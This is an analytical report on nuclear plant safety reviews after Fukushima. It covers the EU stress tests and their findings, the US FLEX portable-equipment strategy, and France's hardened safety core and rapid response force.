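The British operators had prepared about ten years earlier for accidents outside the design basis. They kept equipment in containers at one central site and could deliver it to any plant within ten hours of declaring an off-site emergency. That delivery time suits gas-cooled reactors, which heat up slowly, but would be too long for a plant like Olkiluoto. Even at a gas-cooled reactor, it leaves little time to spare if staff are slow to declare the emergency.

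### Reviewing the operators' answers

Operators had from June to 31 October 2011 to assess their own plants and propose improvements. National regulators then reviewed the assessments, added requirements where they saw fit, and sent a national report to the Commission by the end of the year.

From January 2012, more than 70 reviewers from 24 European countries, most of them experienced regulators, examined the national reports. They sent over 2,000 written questions, then met in Luxembourg for two weeks, where each country's regulators presented their report to three teams, one for each part of the test. In March, teams of eight visited each country for three or four days and inspected one plant they had chosen. Nobody reviewed their own country. Experts from the United States, Japan and Canada observed. Reviewers visited eight more sites in September, bringing the total in the EU to 23,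 according to the European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012).

The stress tests were a large effort for one year, but each stage had less evidence to work from than the one before. The operators knew their plants, the regulators checked the operators' work, and the peer reviewers mainly checked the regulators' reports. Countries with many reactors often reported by reactor type instead of plant by plant. ENSREG admitted that the reviewers had difficulty judging in the time available whether plants complied with their licences, and that the country visits gave them only "a snapshot".

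Countries also defined the same terms differently. Most defined station blackout as the loss of all alternating-current power, but some meant only the loss of the supply that protects against design-basis accidents. Some counted a well or a lake as an alternative heat sink, while others counted releasing steam into the air. The reviewers tried to compare the underlying calculations, but these differences make a simple ranking of countries unreliable.

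### Margins that operators could not measure

ENSREG judged that practically all the operators had properly analysed the loss of power and cooling, the second part of the test. The first part, on earthquakes and floods, went much less well. Most countries described their design basis adequately, but few found the cliff edges beyond it. Nearly half the countries did no formal analysis of earthquake margins and instead cited general reasons why margins should exist. Only a few raised the flood level in steps, as the specification required.

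ENSREG suggested that time had been too short and that some methods were immature, especially for extreme weather. But many countries also argued that they could ignore a flood much above the design basis because it was so unlikely, an argument the specification had been written to exclude. ENSREG accepted this argument only where geography made such a flood practically impossible, and asked the other countries to do the analysis. All the countries concluded that a tsunami was either unrealistic at their sites or covered by other floods, much as the French rule of 1984 had assumed.

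The difference between analysing a blackout and judging a flood margin bears on how far any revision can prepare a plant for an unforeseen event. To analyse a blackout, an operator needs to know how much water and fuel the plant has and how fast the core heats up, all of which it can measure or calculate. To judge a flood margin, it must also imagine water at a height that its own experts consider implausible. Part of the difficulty was unwillingness, because an operator can trace where another metre of water would go without forecasting a flood. Many countries that skipped this exercise still found useful improvements, such as raising the openings into protected rooms.

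### What the tests found

The national regulators concluded that no plant needed to close for technical reasons, but that practically every plant needed improvements, with hundreds of measures in total. The Commission published counts of the main shortcomings in a question-and-answer text, reprinted in EUbusiness' *Nuclear stress tests* (2012). The table uses these counts except in the last row, which uses the figure of four from the Commission's main document instead of the question-and-answer text's five. The four are Olkiluoto 1 and 2 and two similar Swedish reactors, Forsmark 1 and 2.

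| Shortcoming | Reactors, out of 145 |
|---|---|
| Emergency equipment not stored where it would survive general devastation | 81 |
| Severe-accident guidelines missing or not covering every state, including shutdown | 79 |
| Flood protection not based on a 10,000-year flood | 62 |
| Earthquake protection not based on a 10,000-year earthquake | 54 |
| No passive devices to prevent hydrogen explosions in a severe accident | 40 |
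| No filtered vent for the containment | 32 |
| No backup control room for emergencies | 24 |
| Less than an hour to act after a blackout | 4 |

The Commission also gave 54 as the number of reactors on the sites that peer reviewers visited, but the two figures match by coincidence. The technical summary lists each reactor separately, and its table supports both.

Of the 54 reactors in the earthquake figure, more than a third of the EU's total, 52 were French and two were Romanian. When France chose its design earthquakes, it estimated their probability at only three plants, so nobody could say whether the level at the others corresponded to a 10,000-year earthquake. Some of those plants may have been well protected. Romania had designed for a 1,000-year earthquake but had since shown that the equipment needed for a safe shutdown could withstand a much rarer one. The flood figure was also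 mostly French, with 58 reactors in France, three at Tihange in Belgium and one at Borssele in the Netherlands.

The hydrogen count also overstates the danger, because 18 of the 40 reactors were British gas-cooled reactors, for which the technical summary does not treat hydrogen as a serious risk. Other counts depended on how a deficiency was defined. The Commission reported that 10 reactors had no on-site instruments to record earthquakes, but that 121 needed such instruments "installed or improved".

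The largest count, for storage, was more worrying because it concerned equipment that staff would need after an unforeseen event. The reviewers found that the mobile diesel generators at Kozloduy in Bulgaria needed better protection against earthquakes beyond the design basis. The fire brigade buildings at Czech and Slovak plants needed strengthening. American plants had made the same mistake with the equipment they acquired after 2001.

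Some plants were already well protected whatever the cause of an accident. The newer German reactors had bunkered systems, with their own diesel generators, pumps and water behind walls designed for extreme events. Swiss plants had three independent ways to shut down safely, one of which could run without help for at least ten hours, and three Swiss sites could draw cooling water from protected wells. In 2011 Switzerland opened a floodproof and earthquake-proof store for emergency equipment at Reitnau. The German and Swiss bunkers predated Fukushima, so regulators elsewhere could have required similar ones before the accident. France adopted the idea in its "hard core" of equipment.

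The Commission also found that, in many cases, operators had still not carried out the plant safety measures that countries agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The missing vents and hydrogen devices are among these precautions against a melting core.

The Commission estimated that improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, and €10 billion to €25 billion in total. Multiplying the per-reactor range by 132 reactors gives about €4 billion to €26 billion, so the lower total implies that most reactors would need more than the minimum. The estimate came from the French regulator, which oversaw more than a third of the EU's reactors, and the Commission said that the national plans would have to confirm it.

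### Attack on a separate track

The regulators' test covered accidents and natural events. EU governments set up a separate group of security experts, which met from September 2011 to May 2012 and discussed physical protection, deliberate aircraft crashes, cyberattacks, emergency planning and training. The group did not examine individual plants, and its recommendations were general, such as ratifying an international convention on protecting nuclear material and inviting IAEA advisory missions.

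The stress tests depended on published reports and foreign reviewers, but countries control their own security and have good reasons to keep its details secret. It was therefore sensible to keep security somewhat separate from the tests. As a result, though, nobody compared European plants' resistance to attack in the way that reviewers compared their resistance to a blackout.

Neither track fully covered aircraft crashes. The Commission's question-and-answer text said that the tests covered them, at least indirectly. Its technical summary said that the safety assessments had not explicitly considered a crash as the starting event, but that the analysis of blackouts and lost cooling covered many of its effects. That is true for a crash that cuts the plant's power, but the analysis does not cover burning fuel inside a building or damage to the containment. It is also little help against attackers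 who deliberately destroy the backup systems as well.

Some countries went further. The German review considered three sizes of aircraft, from a Starfighter jet to a large airliner, and treated the impact and the fire separately. Belgium produced a national report on terrorism, cyberattacks, aircraft and toxic gas, but kept it out of the peer review. In EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2012)571* (2012), which reprints the later parts of the Commission's main document, the Commission admits that neither track had answered every relevant question about aircraft.

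### The 10,000-year benchmark

The peer reviewers recommended that every plant, old or new, should withstand natural hazards with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year. They also recommended that every plant should withstand earthquake ground acceleration of at least 0.1 g, even in regions with little seismic activity. ENSREG's *Compilation of recommendations and suggestions* (2012) repeated both points for national regulators to consider.

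Many countries already used the 10,000-year level, and a few used the 100,000-year level. The table applies the return-period formula to a single site over 40 years.

| Level in use or proposed | Return period | Chance of exceedance in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather at Belgian plants | about 100 years | 33% |
| Flood at Tihange, original design | 400 years | 9.5% |
| French flood rule, before its added margins | 1,000 years | 3.9% |
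| Dykes around Borssele, legal requirement | 4,000 years | 1.0% |
| ENSREG's benchmark | 10,000 years | 0.4% |

Tihange, on the river Meuse, had the most to gain from the stress tests. It still had a 400-year design flood in 2011, although Belgium had considered the Blayais flood in its review of 2006 and 2007. A common benchmark made this weakness easy to see. The operator planned to adopt the 10,000-year flood as the new design basis, seal the buildings as the French had done after Blayais, and protect the emergency power supply.

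The French regulators objected that nobody could calculate a 10,000-year flood with enough confidence, except in special cases such as small river catchments. They preferred a 1,000-year level with an added margin or a combination of events. They were right about the calculation, but a target can still be useful when nobody can calculate precisely whether a plant meets it. France adopted the 10,000-year target in its flood guide of January 2013.

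WENRA responded similarly in 2014, adding a section on natural hazards to its reference levels, the common requirements that its members have agreed to put into national rules. The section limited the yearly probability of each design-basis event to 1 in 10,000, and allowed an equivalent level of safety where engineers could not calculate the probability with acceptable certainty.

The benchmark applies only to hazards that someone has estimated, so the reviewers also asked for formal margins beyond it and for equipment that would survive events "significantly beyond the design basis".

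ENSREG also recommended that operators re-evaluate natural hazards at least every ten years. All 17 countries already reviewed their plants that often, and most included earthquakes and floods in the review. But operators could skip the hazard study if they showed that nothing significant had changed since the last one. This exception is risky, because an operator that has not repeated the study may not know what has changed. Even so, the European plants were better placed than Fukushima Daiichi, where no rule required a reassessment.

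### From recommendations to action plans

Neither ENSREG nor the Commission could give orders to a plant, because countries had joined the tests voluntarily and kept legal responsibility for nuclear safety. Many of the recommendations were only that national regulators "consider" a measure. ENSREG therefore agreed in July 2012 that each country would publish an action plan by the end of the year, and regulators planned to review one another's plans at a workshop on 22 to 26 April 2013, according to NS Energy, a trade publication.

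The Commission wanted stronger law as well. The EU's nuclear safety directive set out who was responsible for safety but contained no technical requirements. In 2014 the member states amended it to require a safety reassessment of each plant at least every ten years and a joint peer review of one topic at least every six years. The regulators picked the ageing of equipment for the first review, in 2017, and fire protection for the second. Neither topic had been a main subject of the stress tests, so this part of the follow-up went beyond the kind of event that had prompted it.

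Work on the action plans has lasted much longer than the tests. ENSREG publishes progress reports about every two years, and countries can keep updating their plans until they have carried out all the recommendations. The latest report on its website dates from 2023, which suggests that some measures were still unfinished 12 years after the accident.

### The critics and the regulators' replies

At a public meeting in Brussels in January 2012, participants generally welcomed the tests but doubted their independence and questioned what they left out. Several groups wanted the reviewers to cover emergency plans for people near the plants. In the EU, 111 reactors had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres. The reviewers replied that emergency planning was outside their mandate, and the Commission ordered a separate study.

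Ageing was another gap in the stress tests. Coping times are valid only if pipes, valves and the reactor vessel are as strong as calculated. In the summer of 2012, inspectors found signs of flaws in the steel of the reactor vessel at Doel 3 in Belgium, a plant whose site the peer reviewers had visited. Regulators could fairly reply that such inspections belong to their ordinary supervision and that ten-year reviews exist to catch gradual decline, but critics wanted somebody to test that supervision. The Commission also asked regulators to look at ageing more closely in future reviews.

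The omission of safety culture, the habits and attitudes that lead an organisation to notice and act on danger, is harder to defend. The Commission attributed the underestimate of the tsunami mostly to "human, systemic and organisational factors", yet the common European test assessed mainly equipment, procedures and time. TEPCO could have completed such a test without its managers changing how they treated an unwelcome calculation. France was an exception. ASN (2012) reported that it had extended its own review to human, organisational and social factors and to all nuclear facilities, and had examined 80 priority facilities in 2011.

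The tests had no pass mark, so no plant could fail them. ENSREG had defined them as an assessment of safety margins, and the authorities that had licensed the plants also decided whether they could keep running. The conclusion that no plant needed to close is therefore weak evidence that all of them were safe enough. Germany shut eight of its reactors after Fukushima without waiting for the results.

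A pass mark would have had drawbacks too. Operators at risk of failing would have had a reason to choose favourable assumptions, and the cautious estimate of 30 to 40 minutes at Olkiluoto might have been longer. Without one, the tests produced a long list of improvements that operators had proposed themselves. It might have worked better to look for weaknesses without penalties and then set binding limits based on the findings, such as a minimum coping time for every reactor. The technical summary recommended ensuring that every plant had enough time to restore its safety functions, without relying only on staff actions, but did not specify a minimum time.

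The regulators defended the tests. ASN said that the work had taken 500 person-years, that regulators had published their methods and results, and that it had made the improvements in France binding. Günther Oettinger, the EU energy commissioner, also called the tests "strict, serious" (Agence Europe, *Commission says there will be no let up in stress tests*, 2012).

By then the regulators and the Commission were in dispute. On 5 October 2012, the day after the Commission published its conclusions, ASN complained that no regulator had taken part in writing them. It also said that the Commission had ignored important recommendations, such as preparing for accidents at several reactors on one site and for rapid help from outside. The first complaint was fair, but the second was overstated, because the Commission's documents recommended more analysis of multi-reactor accidents and listed rescue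 teams and equipment that could quickly reach a plant.

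## FLEX, the portable equipment strategy for US reactors, from 2012

On 12 March 2012, the NRC ordered American operators to prepare every reactor for a long blackout. Operators comply with the order, EA-12-049, through FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies", which relies on portable pumps and generators. The industry had proposed this strategy three months before the order.

Of the American revisions, FLEX comes closest to protecting plants regardless of the cause of an accident. Its planners started with the safety functions a plant might lose, without asking what caused the loss. But they had to assume particular hazards to decide where to keep the pumps and how staff would reach them.

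### An order without hours

The NRC's *Issuance of Order to Modify Licenses* (2012) required operators to be able to cool the core and the used-fuel pools and keep the containment intact after an external event beyond the design basis. They had to be able to do this without AC power or normal access to the ultimate heat sink, at every reactor on the site at once and in every operating state, including shutdown. The measures that followed the attacks of 2001 had assumed damage to part of a single reactor. Operators also had to give the equipment used for these tasks "reasonable protection" from external events.

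Operators had until 28 February 2013 to submit their plans. They then had to carry them out within two refuelling cycles or by the end of 2016, whichever came first.

The order divided the response into three phases, as the task force had proposed, but it left out the task force's times of 8 and 72 hours. The NRC acknowledged that outside comments had moved its staff towards a "performance-based" approach, in which the regulator sets the result and the operator chooses the means. Blake (2014) reported in the trade magazine *Nuclear News* that the agency still planned a separate rule with the 8-hour and 72-hour requirements. By 2019, when it made the order permanent, the NRC (2019) considered that the order had addressed all of Recommendation 4.

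This gave operators considerable freedom. A plant whose batteries last five hours can comply if its staff can connect a generator in three, whereas the task force would have required it to install equipment that lasted eight hours. This flexibility suits reactors of different designs and probably saved money, but it makes a plant's safety depend on its operator's estimate of how quickly people can work after a disaster.

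### What the planners assumed

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2016) contains the detailed instructions. The institute issued the first edition in August 2012, and the NRC accepted it as a way to comply with the order. According to the guide, "No specific initiating event is used". The guide starts from assumptions about what is lost and what still works.

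| Assumed lost | Assumed to work |
|---|---|
| The grid, with no prospect of an early return | The control rods, which all enter the core |
| All permanently installed emergency generators | The batteries and the circuits they feed |
| The pumps that bring in river or sea water | The water itself and any strong pipes leading to it |
| Equipment that could not withstand the design-basis hazards | Equipment that could |
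| | Everyone on shift, with no attack under way |

The plant must cope for as long as necessary. Planners at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona worked from the same premise, assuming that neither the power nor the heat sink would return, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

A reactor can survive without its usual heat sink if it can release heat another way. In a pressurised-water reactor, operators can boil water in the steam generators and release the steam into the air, as long as they can keep adding water. In a boiling-water reactor, the heat collects in a pool inside the containment, and operators may eventually have to vent the containment to remove it.

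The assumptions in the right-hand column of the table make the FLEX scenario less severe than the accident that prompted it. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami also disabled batteries and switchboards, whereas a FLEX plan assumes that the batteries work and that the switchboards survive if the plant has protected them to its existing standard. The plan therefore does not have to show that a plant would survive what happened at Unit 1.

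To allow for some loss of instruments, the institute requires each plant to have instructions for reading key measurements with a handheld meter, close to where the cable leaves the containment, and for controlling critical equipment without its normal control power. Such instructions would have helped the operators at Fukushima, who could not tell which reactor was in more danger. Portable generators might also replace a flooded battery. But the institute does not require the same analysis, training and step-by-step procedures for such variations, because nobody could list them all.

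That is a reasonable defence of having a limit, but it does not explain why the limit should exclude a failure that had just happened. A stronger defence is that the guide's main scenario already tests the skills that a worse one would require. Staff who have practised connecting a generator to a charger are better prepared to improvise.

### From the first minute to the third day

In the first phase, the plant relies on installed equipment that runs without alternating current, usually a pump driven by the reactor's steam. In the second, staff connect portable equipment kept at or near the site. In the third, equipment arrives from elsewhere.

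Each plant calculates its own times. The example below is for a pressurised-water reactor. Times marked with an asterisk come from the guide, and the others are assumptions chosen to show how the phases depend on each other.

| Time after the blackout | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The reactor shuts down, and the steam-driven pump starts to feed the steam generators |
| First 30–60 minutes* | Operators make sure that the pump is running, by hand if necessary |
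| 1 hour | They declare an extended blackout and switch off everything that the batteries do not need to supply |
| 6 hours | Staff finish connecting a portable generator, which recharges the batteries |
| 8.5 hours | The batteries would have run out |
| 12 hours | A portable pump is ready to replace the steam-driven one |
| 24 hours* | The earliest time at which the plan may rely on equipment from outside |
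| 72 hours* | Outside suppliers can provide a continuous flow of fuel and other supplies |

Suppose the battery can deliver 400 amperes for four hours, or 1,600 ampere-hours. After one hour at full load, 1,200 ampere-hours remain. If the operators then cut the load to 160 amperes, the battery lasts another 7.5 hours, until hour 8.5. Setting up the generator takes five hours, so if work starts at hour 1, the generator is ready at hour 6, with 2.5 hours to spare.

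If the operators hesitate for one more hour, only 800 ampere-hours remain and the battery runs out at hour 7. The generator is also ready an hour later, at hour 7. The one-hour delay therefore eliminates the whole 2.5-hour margin, because it drains the battery faster and postpones the generator.

The institute warns that operators must promptly decide that a blackout is extended. This is difficult because their first duty is to restore the normal supply, and an extended blackout looks like an ordinary one at first. At Blayais, operators who were already following the procedure for loss of the grid did not act on the high-water alarm.

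Switching to a portable pump is also difficult, because operators first have to lower the pressure, which they could not do in time at Unit 3 of Fukushima Daiichi. The guide requires boiling-water reactors to have a way to reduce the pressure. Operators of pressurised-water reactors may need to cool and depressurise the steam generators before they switch pumps. Each plant must also have a primary and an alternate connection point. The primary one must be permanently installed and fit both the plant's own equipment and equipment brought from outside.

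Some of the preparations are simple. Staff need torches or headlamps, and keys or cutters for locked valves. They may have to open cabinet doors to keep electronics cool once the ventilation stops. If moving a generator or pump during an accident would take too long, the plant can keep it where it will be used.

For the third phase, the industry set up response centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and Phoenix, Arizona. According to the NRC's *Environmental Assessment Supporting the Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events Final Rule* (2019), they hold equipment and replacement parts that can go to any plant in the country. Operators must arrange deliveries by contract, choose an area to receive them and plan how to move the equipment from there. A single event must not be able to cut off the supply, which is a reason to have two centres far apart. The NRC can inspect the arrangements without notice.

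The guide does not require detailed plans beyond 72 hours, because the institute expects the plant to be stable by then and outside organisations to be able to help. The guide also assumes that access to the site will be almost normal within 24 hours. Vehicles could reach both Fukushima Daiichi and Blayais within a day, but the institute's table of floods gives the possible duration of a river flood as "Many Hours to Months". Plants have to review their access routes and consider air transport after an earthquake, but a plant surrounded by water for two weeks would not fit the 24-hour assumption.

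### The spare set

Operators must keep enough portable equipment for every reactor on the site, plus one spare set. The industry calls this N+1, where N is the number of reactors. A site with two reactors needs three pumps and three power supplies, or two pumps if each is large enough for both reactors.

The rule has exceptions. If a plant has two separate ways to perform the same function, neither needs a spare. Supporting equipment, such as vehicles for clearing debris, does not need one either. For hoses and cables, a plant can either keep spare lengths equal to 10% of the total, including at least one of the longest sections, or keep enough to replace the longest single run.

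The spare set may also be out of service for up to 90 days at a time. The institute chose this period to match plants' 12-week maintenance scheduling cycle, so that work on spares would not displace more important work. If a failure leaves too few sets for the reactors, the operator must start restoring the sets within 72 hours and have a substitute arrangement within seven days.

Operators buy ordinary commercial equipment, which is cheaper and easier to replace than nuclear-grade equipment. They test it on arrival and maintain it to an industry standard, but do not have to verify the manufacturer's quality controls. The institute considers trailers designed for road transport to construction sites rugged enough to work after an earthquake.

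Whether this is good enough depends on how often the machines fail and what else can go wrong. The next table is for a two-reactor site that needs two working sets. It is based on illustrative, not measured, figures. Each set has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. There is also a 2% chance that a steam-driven pump fails early on and a 5% chance that staff do not connect the equipment in time.

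| Portable sets on site | Chance that fewer than two work | Chance that the whole plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 16% |
| 3 (the N+1 rule) | 0.7% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 6.9% |

The first spare is very valuable, but a second would add little because most of the remaining risk comes from the steam-driven pump and the staff. If the spare were away for the full 90-day allowance every year, the average chance of having too few working sets would rise from 0.7% to about 3%.

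The calculation is optimistic in that it leaves out common-cause failures, such as a defect shared by three generators of the same model.

A probabilistic risk assessment that includes FLEX has to consider the machines, the crew and the route between the store and the reactor. Testing can provide good reliability figures for the machines, but the crew's performance and the state of the route depend on the event, since the same crew would be slower in a hurricane than in a drill. A single failure rate for FLEX would therefore be misleading, and an assessment that counted only the machines would give the plant too much credit.

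### Where the generality ends

The institute grouped external hazards into five classes and set storage rules for each so that the portable equipment would survive the event.

| Hazard | Sites that must plan for it | Main ways to protect the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | All | A building that can withstand the safe shutdown earthquake or meets the general American standard for building loads, or open ground away from anything that could fall |
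| Flood | Those that need barriers or watertight doors against the design-basis flood | Storage above the design-basis flood level, a floodproof building, or removal to safety after a warning |
| Hurricane or tornado | Those where winds above 130 miles (209 kilometres) an hour have at least a 1 in 1 million chance a year | A building designed for such winds or, for tornadoes only, stores that are far enough apart |
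| Snow, ice and cold | Most sites outside the far south | A building that can carry the load, kept warm enough for engines to start |
| Heat | All | Storage at a temperature at which the equipment will work |

Most American tornadoes travel from the west or south-west, so the institute advises plants to place their stores on a north-south line, where a single tornado is unlikely to hit both. Separation does not count as protection against a hurricane, which would strike both stores.

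The flood rules are weaker because they rely on the design-basis level. The institute calls a site "dry" if the plant stands above that level, and a dry site can skip the rest of the flood evaluation. The main buildings at Fukushima Daiichi would have counted as dry, since they stood almost 4 metres above TEPCO's official estimate. A store of portable pumps beside them would have met the height rule, but the tsunami would have flooded it. The rule would not have required putting the store on the higher natural ground, where it would have survived.

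The protection is also uneven across hazards. The maps for hurricanes and tornadoes show winds with a return period of a million years, while the flood rule uses whatever level the plant's designers chose, and a flood of that level may be far more likely. The NRC noted that American operators were recalculating their flood levels while they prepared FLEX. Some therefore had to choose storage sites and connection points before they knew the new levels. Later editions of the guide added a method for checking the plans against the new figures. It also allows a plant to prepare a hazard-specific strategy, which assumes only the losses that one particular event would cause.

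The institute left out extreme straight-line winds, which blow in one direction over a wide area. It accepted that they could cut the grid but judged that they would not contribute much to the combined loss of power and heat sink. That judgement depends on the cause of the loss, although the strategy was supposed to apply regardless of cause.

Deployment also depends on the hazard. An earthquake may soften the ground along a route enough to stop a trailer, so plants must check for this. After a tornado, staff need a vehicle to clear debris, and the plant must protect that vehicle too. Storage doors must open without grid or emergency power. During a flood, the usual connection point may be under water. Plants can prepare for each of these problems only if they anticipate it.

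The institute reasoned that an extreme event is unlikely to coincide with a shutdown, because reactors spend less than 10% of their time shut down. Plants must still have pumps and connections that can cool a shut-down reactor, but they do not have to analyse the sequence of events. Yet operators may have very little time to restore cooling to a reactor that is open for refuelling, as the European tests showed. The argument from probability is fair for any one reactor but weaker for a whole site, since three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were shut down when the earthquake struck.

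### Staff under stress

FLEX cautiously assumes that a site has only its minimum crew on duty, as it might at night or on a weekend, but it also assumes that the whole crew is available, with no allowance for injuries. The same few people may have to shed battery loads, clear a road, tow a generator and lay hoses at every reactor on the site.

Plants must identify the tasks that have a deadline and show, through walk-throughs or drills, that staff can complete them in time. Walk-throughs and drills help plants measure distances and find hoses that do not fit, but they are less useful for predicting how people will work in the dark after an earthquake, with aftershocks, rising radiation or explosions like those at Fukushima.

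The institute also limited training, advising that operators' training for these events should not receive "undue weight" compared with other subjects. It said plants would not upgrade their full control-room simulators for FLEX. There is good reason for these limits because ordinary faults are much more common than extreme floods and operators have limited time to train, but portable equipment depends more on practice than a permanently installed pump does.

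### Portable or permanent

The industry's case for FLEX begins with Pietrangelo's point to the commissioners that somebody can always postulate a worse event. The institute adds that the same equipment can be used after many kinds of event, and it designed FLEX to fit emergency procedures under which operators already respond to symptoms, such as falling water levels, instead of causes. The equipment can also be useful in less extreme conditions. According to NS Energy, the changes at Palo Verde improved performance and added safety during outages.

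The NRC estimated in 2019 that its permanent rule would cost about $110,000 per site, or $7.2 million in total. This mainly covers checking existing plans against the new wording. It excludes the pumps, the new storage buildings that some sites needed and the two response centres, which the industry had already paid for under the order. No cost test applied to the order because the NRC considered it necessary for adequate protection.

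Critics asked for more permanent equipment. Blake reported that in November 2011 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the NRC to require earthquake-resistant spray systems for used-fuel pools and a safety-grade power supply for the system that tops up the water. The group based its petition on the task force's recommendations.

Another petitioner, Thomas Popik, wanted used-fuel pools to receive water for long periods without staff present. He was concerned about solar storms, which can disturb the earth's magnetic field and cut off the grid for a long time. Such a storm would be difficult for FLEX because the third phase relies on help from the rest of the country. If the storm cut power across much of the continent, every plant would need fuel from suppliers who had also lost electricity, and having a second response centre would help little. In 2019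 the NRC judged that its rule partly answered the petition.

The order includes an example of the permanent alternative, the new units 3 and 4 at Vogtle in Georgia. Their passive systems, which rely on natural forces such as gravity instead of powered pumps, can cool the core, the containment and the used fuel for 72 hours without alternating current or water from outside. The NRC therefore required those units to plan only for the final phase. Building such systems into an old reactor would be very expensive, if possible at all, but adding a protected generator or pump is more realistic. German and Swiss plants had such generators and pumps before 2011, and the institute's guide allows American operators to add them later to lengthen the first phase.

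Permanent equipment is vulnerable because it can't be moved and its designers must choose in advance the flood level and earthquake strength it will withstand. A bunker built slightly too low may fail completely, whereas staff with a few hours' warning can move a trailer uphill. The best division between permanent and portable equipment probably depends on how soon the equipment is needed. Staff can't rely on a trailer in the first hour, so a plant with as little time as Olkiluoto needs installed equipment. Most American reactors depend during the first hours on a steam-driven pump, for which the N+1 rule provides no spare. After that, portable equipment becomes more useful over time, and it can replace a permanent system that has failed for a reason its designers did not expect.

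## Permanent emergency systems in France and new rules in Japan, from 2012

France and Japan relied more than the United States on permanently installed emergency equipment. The French regulator, ASN, required every plant to have a "hardened safety core", a small set of installed systems meant to keep the fuel cool after hazards well above the design basis have disabled everything else. Japan rewrote its rules in July 2013, and existing reactors had to meet the new ones before they could restart.

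### What the hardened safety core contains

ASN (2012) first asked for the hardened safety core in an opinion of 3 January 2012 and gave operators until 30 June to propose its contents. On 26 June it issued 32 decisions based on the stress tests, each with about thirty requirements. On 21 January 2014 it adopted 19 more, which specified the core's aims and how EDF should design it (ASN, 2014). In a critical study, Institut négaWatt (2021) distinguished two strands in the French response. EDF would quickly strengthen its existing emergency arrangements with limited, partly mobile resources, and would build permanent systems more slowly.

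The core combines existing systems that EDF can show would survive with new equipment. The main additions are:

- a last-resort diesel generator for each of the 58 reactors then in operation
- a last-resort water source for each reactor, such as a well
- a new line that supplies the steam generators with water
- a pump and heat exchanger that remove heat from the containment after the core has melted
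- instruments, controls and power distribution that are as independent as possible of the older ones

The separate power distribution addresses a weakness that Fukushima Daiichi exposed, where flooded switchboards made two surviving generators useless.

The decision for Flamanville, a plant on the Channel coast, lists the situations that the hardened core must handle (ASN (2014)). Two have no stated cause: the loss of all electricity and the loss of the ultimate heat sink, apart from any supplies that belong to the core itself. The others are extreme natural hazards and the damage they would leave on the site, and EDF must also consider combinations. The core should stop the fuel from melting. If the fuel melts anyway, even through the reactor vessel, the core should keep the containment intact without venting it. It must also keep the used fuel under water and give staff the readings they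 need to judge the state of the plant.

### How far above the design basis

The core must withstand shaking at least 50% stronger than the site's safe shutdown earthquake, and at least as strong as an earthquake with a return period of 20,000 years. EDF must also allow for the local soil. If a site's safe shutdown earthquake were 0.20 g and its 20,000-year estimate 0.32 g, the 50% rule would give 0.30 g, so the 20,000-year figure would apply. New equipment must meet an even higher level. Over 40 years, the chance of an earthquake beyond the 20,000-year level is 0.2% at a single site and 3.7% at one or more of 19 independent sites.

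The 50% margin probably changed less for existing equipment than one might expect, since qualified equipment usually survives shaking well above its design level. ASN had also concluded from the stress tests that existing margins would prevent a cliff-edge effect if an earthquake exceeded the design level by a limited amount. But EDF now has to demonstrate the margin. It may use realistic calculations for existing equipment, and if these do not show enough margin, it must consider strengthening or replacing the item.

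For wind, lightning, hail and tornadoes, the Flamanville decision set no levels. It told EDF to propose its assumptions by June 2014.

The extreme earthquake level also affected flood protection. At Tricastin, a dyke separates the plant from a canal whose water level is higher than the plant's platform. In September 2017 ASN ordered EDF to shut all four reactors because an earthquake could have made a section of the dyke collapse. EDF reinforced the section, and the reactors restarted that December. In June 2019 ASN gave EDF until the end of 2022 to make the dyke withstand the extreme earthquake defined after Fukushima, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF ordered to extend work on canal at Tricastin* (2019).

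### The rapid response force

The mobile part of the French system is the Nuclear Rapid Response Force (FARN, its French initials). EDF proposed this national team, which brings specialist crews, pumps and generators to a damaged site and can relieve exhausted staff. ASN wanted it to be able to deploy within 24 hours. ASN confirmed that the force could intervene by late 2012 and required it to be fully operational by the end of 2014. EDF also modified the reactors so that the crews could connect their equipment more easily. The connection points must remain usable after the same extreme hazards as the core.

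While the Tricastin reactors were shut, experts simulated the accident that had worried ASN, in which an earthquake broke the dyke, the site flooded, and the plant lost all power and cooling water. According to IRSN's *Repères* (2021), the steam generators would have run dry after 37 hours, and the water level would have fallen below the top of the core after 62. The force could reach the site in 12 hours, well before either point.

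This result depends on the reactors having been off for two weeks, the starting condition EDF chose. By a standard approximation, a reactor produces five or six times as much decay heat one hour after shutdown as after 14 days. Without countermeasures, a large pressurised-water reactor at full power typically lasts only one to four hours in a blackout, so a team that needs 12 hours would arrive too late. A flood could also cut the team off from the site, as ASN had warned in 2011.

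### Delays, cost and unfinished work

| Measure | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stopgap generator at each reactor | 30 June 2013 | Added by then |
| Rapid response force | End of 2014 | Able to intervene by late 2012 |
| Last-resort diesel generators | 31 December 2018, later 31 December 2020 | 35 in service at the end of 2019, the last in 2021 |
| Containment cooling at the 900-megawatt reactors | Staggered by reactor | 25 of 32 at the end of 2025 |
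| Second phase of work at the 900-megawatt reactors, including the new water line to the steam generators | Staggered by reactor | Six of 32 at the end of 2025 |

EDF told ASN that it could not meet the 2018 deadline for the diesels at 54 reactors. ASN accepted that the scale of the work and the particular features of some sites justified the delay. In return, it required EDF to make the existing power sources more robust. The stopgap generators provided some protection in the meantime.

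EDF is installing much of the remaining equipment during each reactor's fourth ten-yearly safety review. In 2023 it asked for more time at the 900-megawatt reactors, citing corrosion found in some pipes, long unplanned outages, strain on the grid and its engineers' workload. ASN agreed, according to World Nuclear News' *ASN to extend deadline for upgrades to 900 MWe reactors*. The extension also let EDF install the same equipment in the same order at different reactors.

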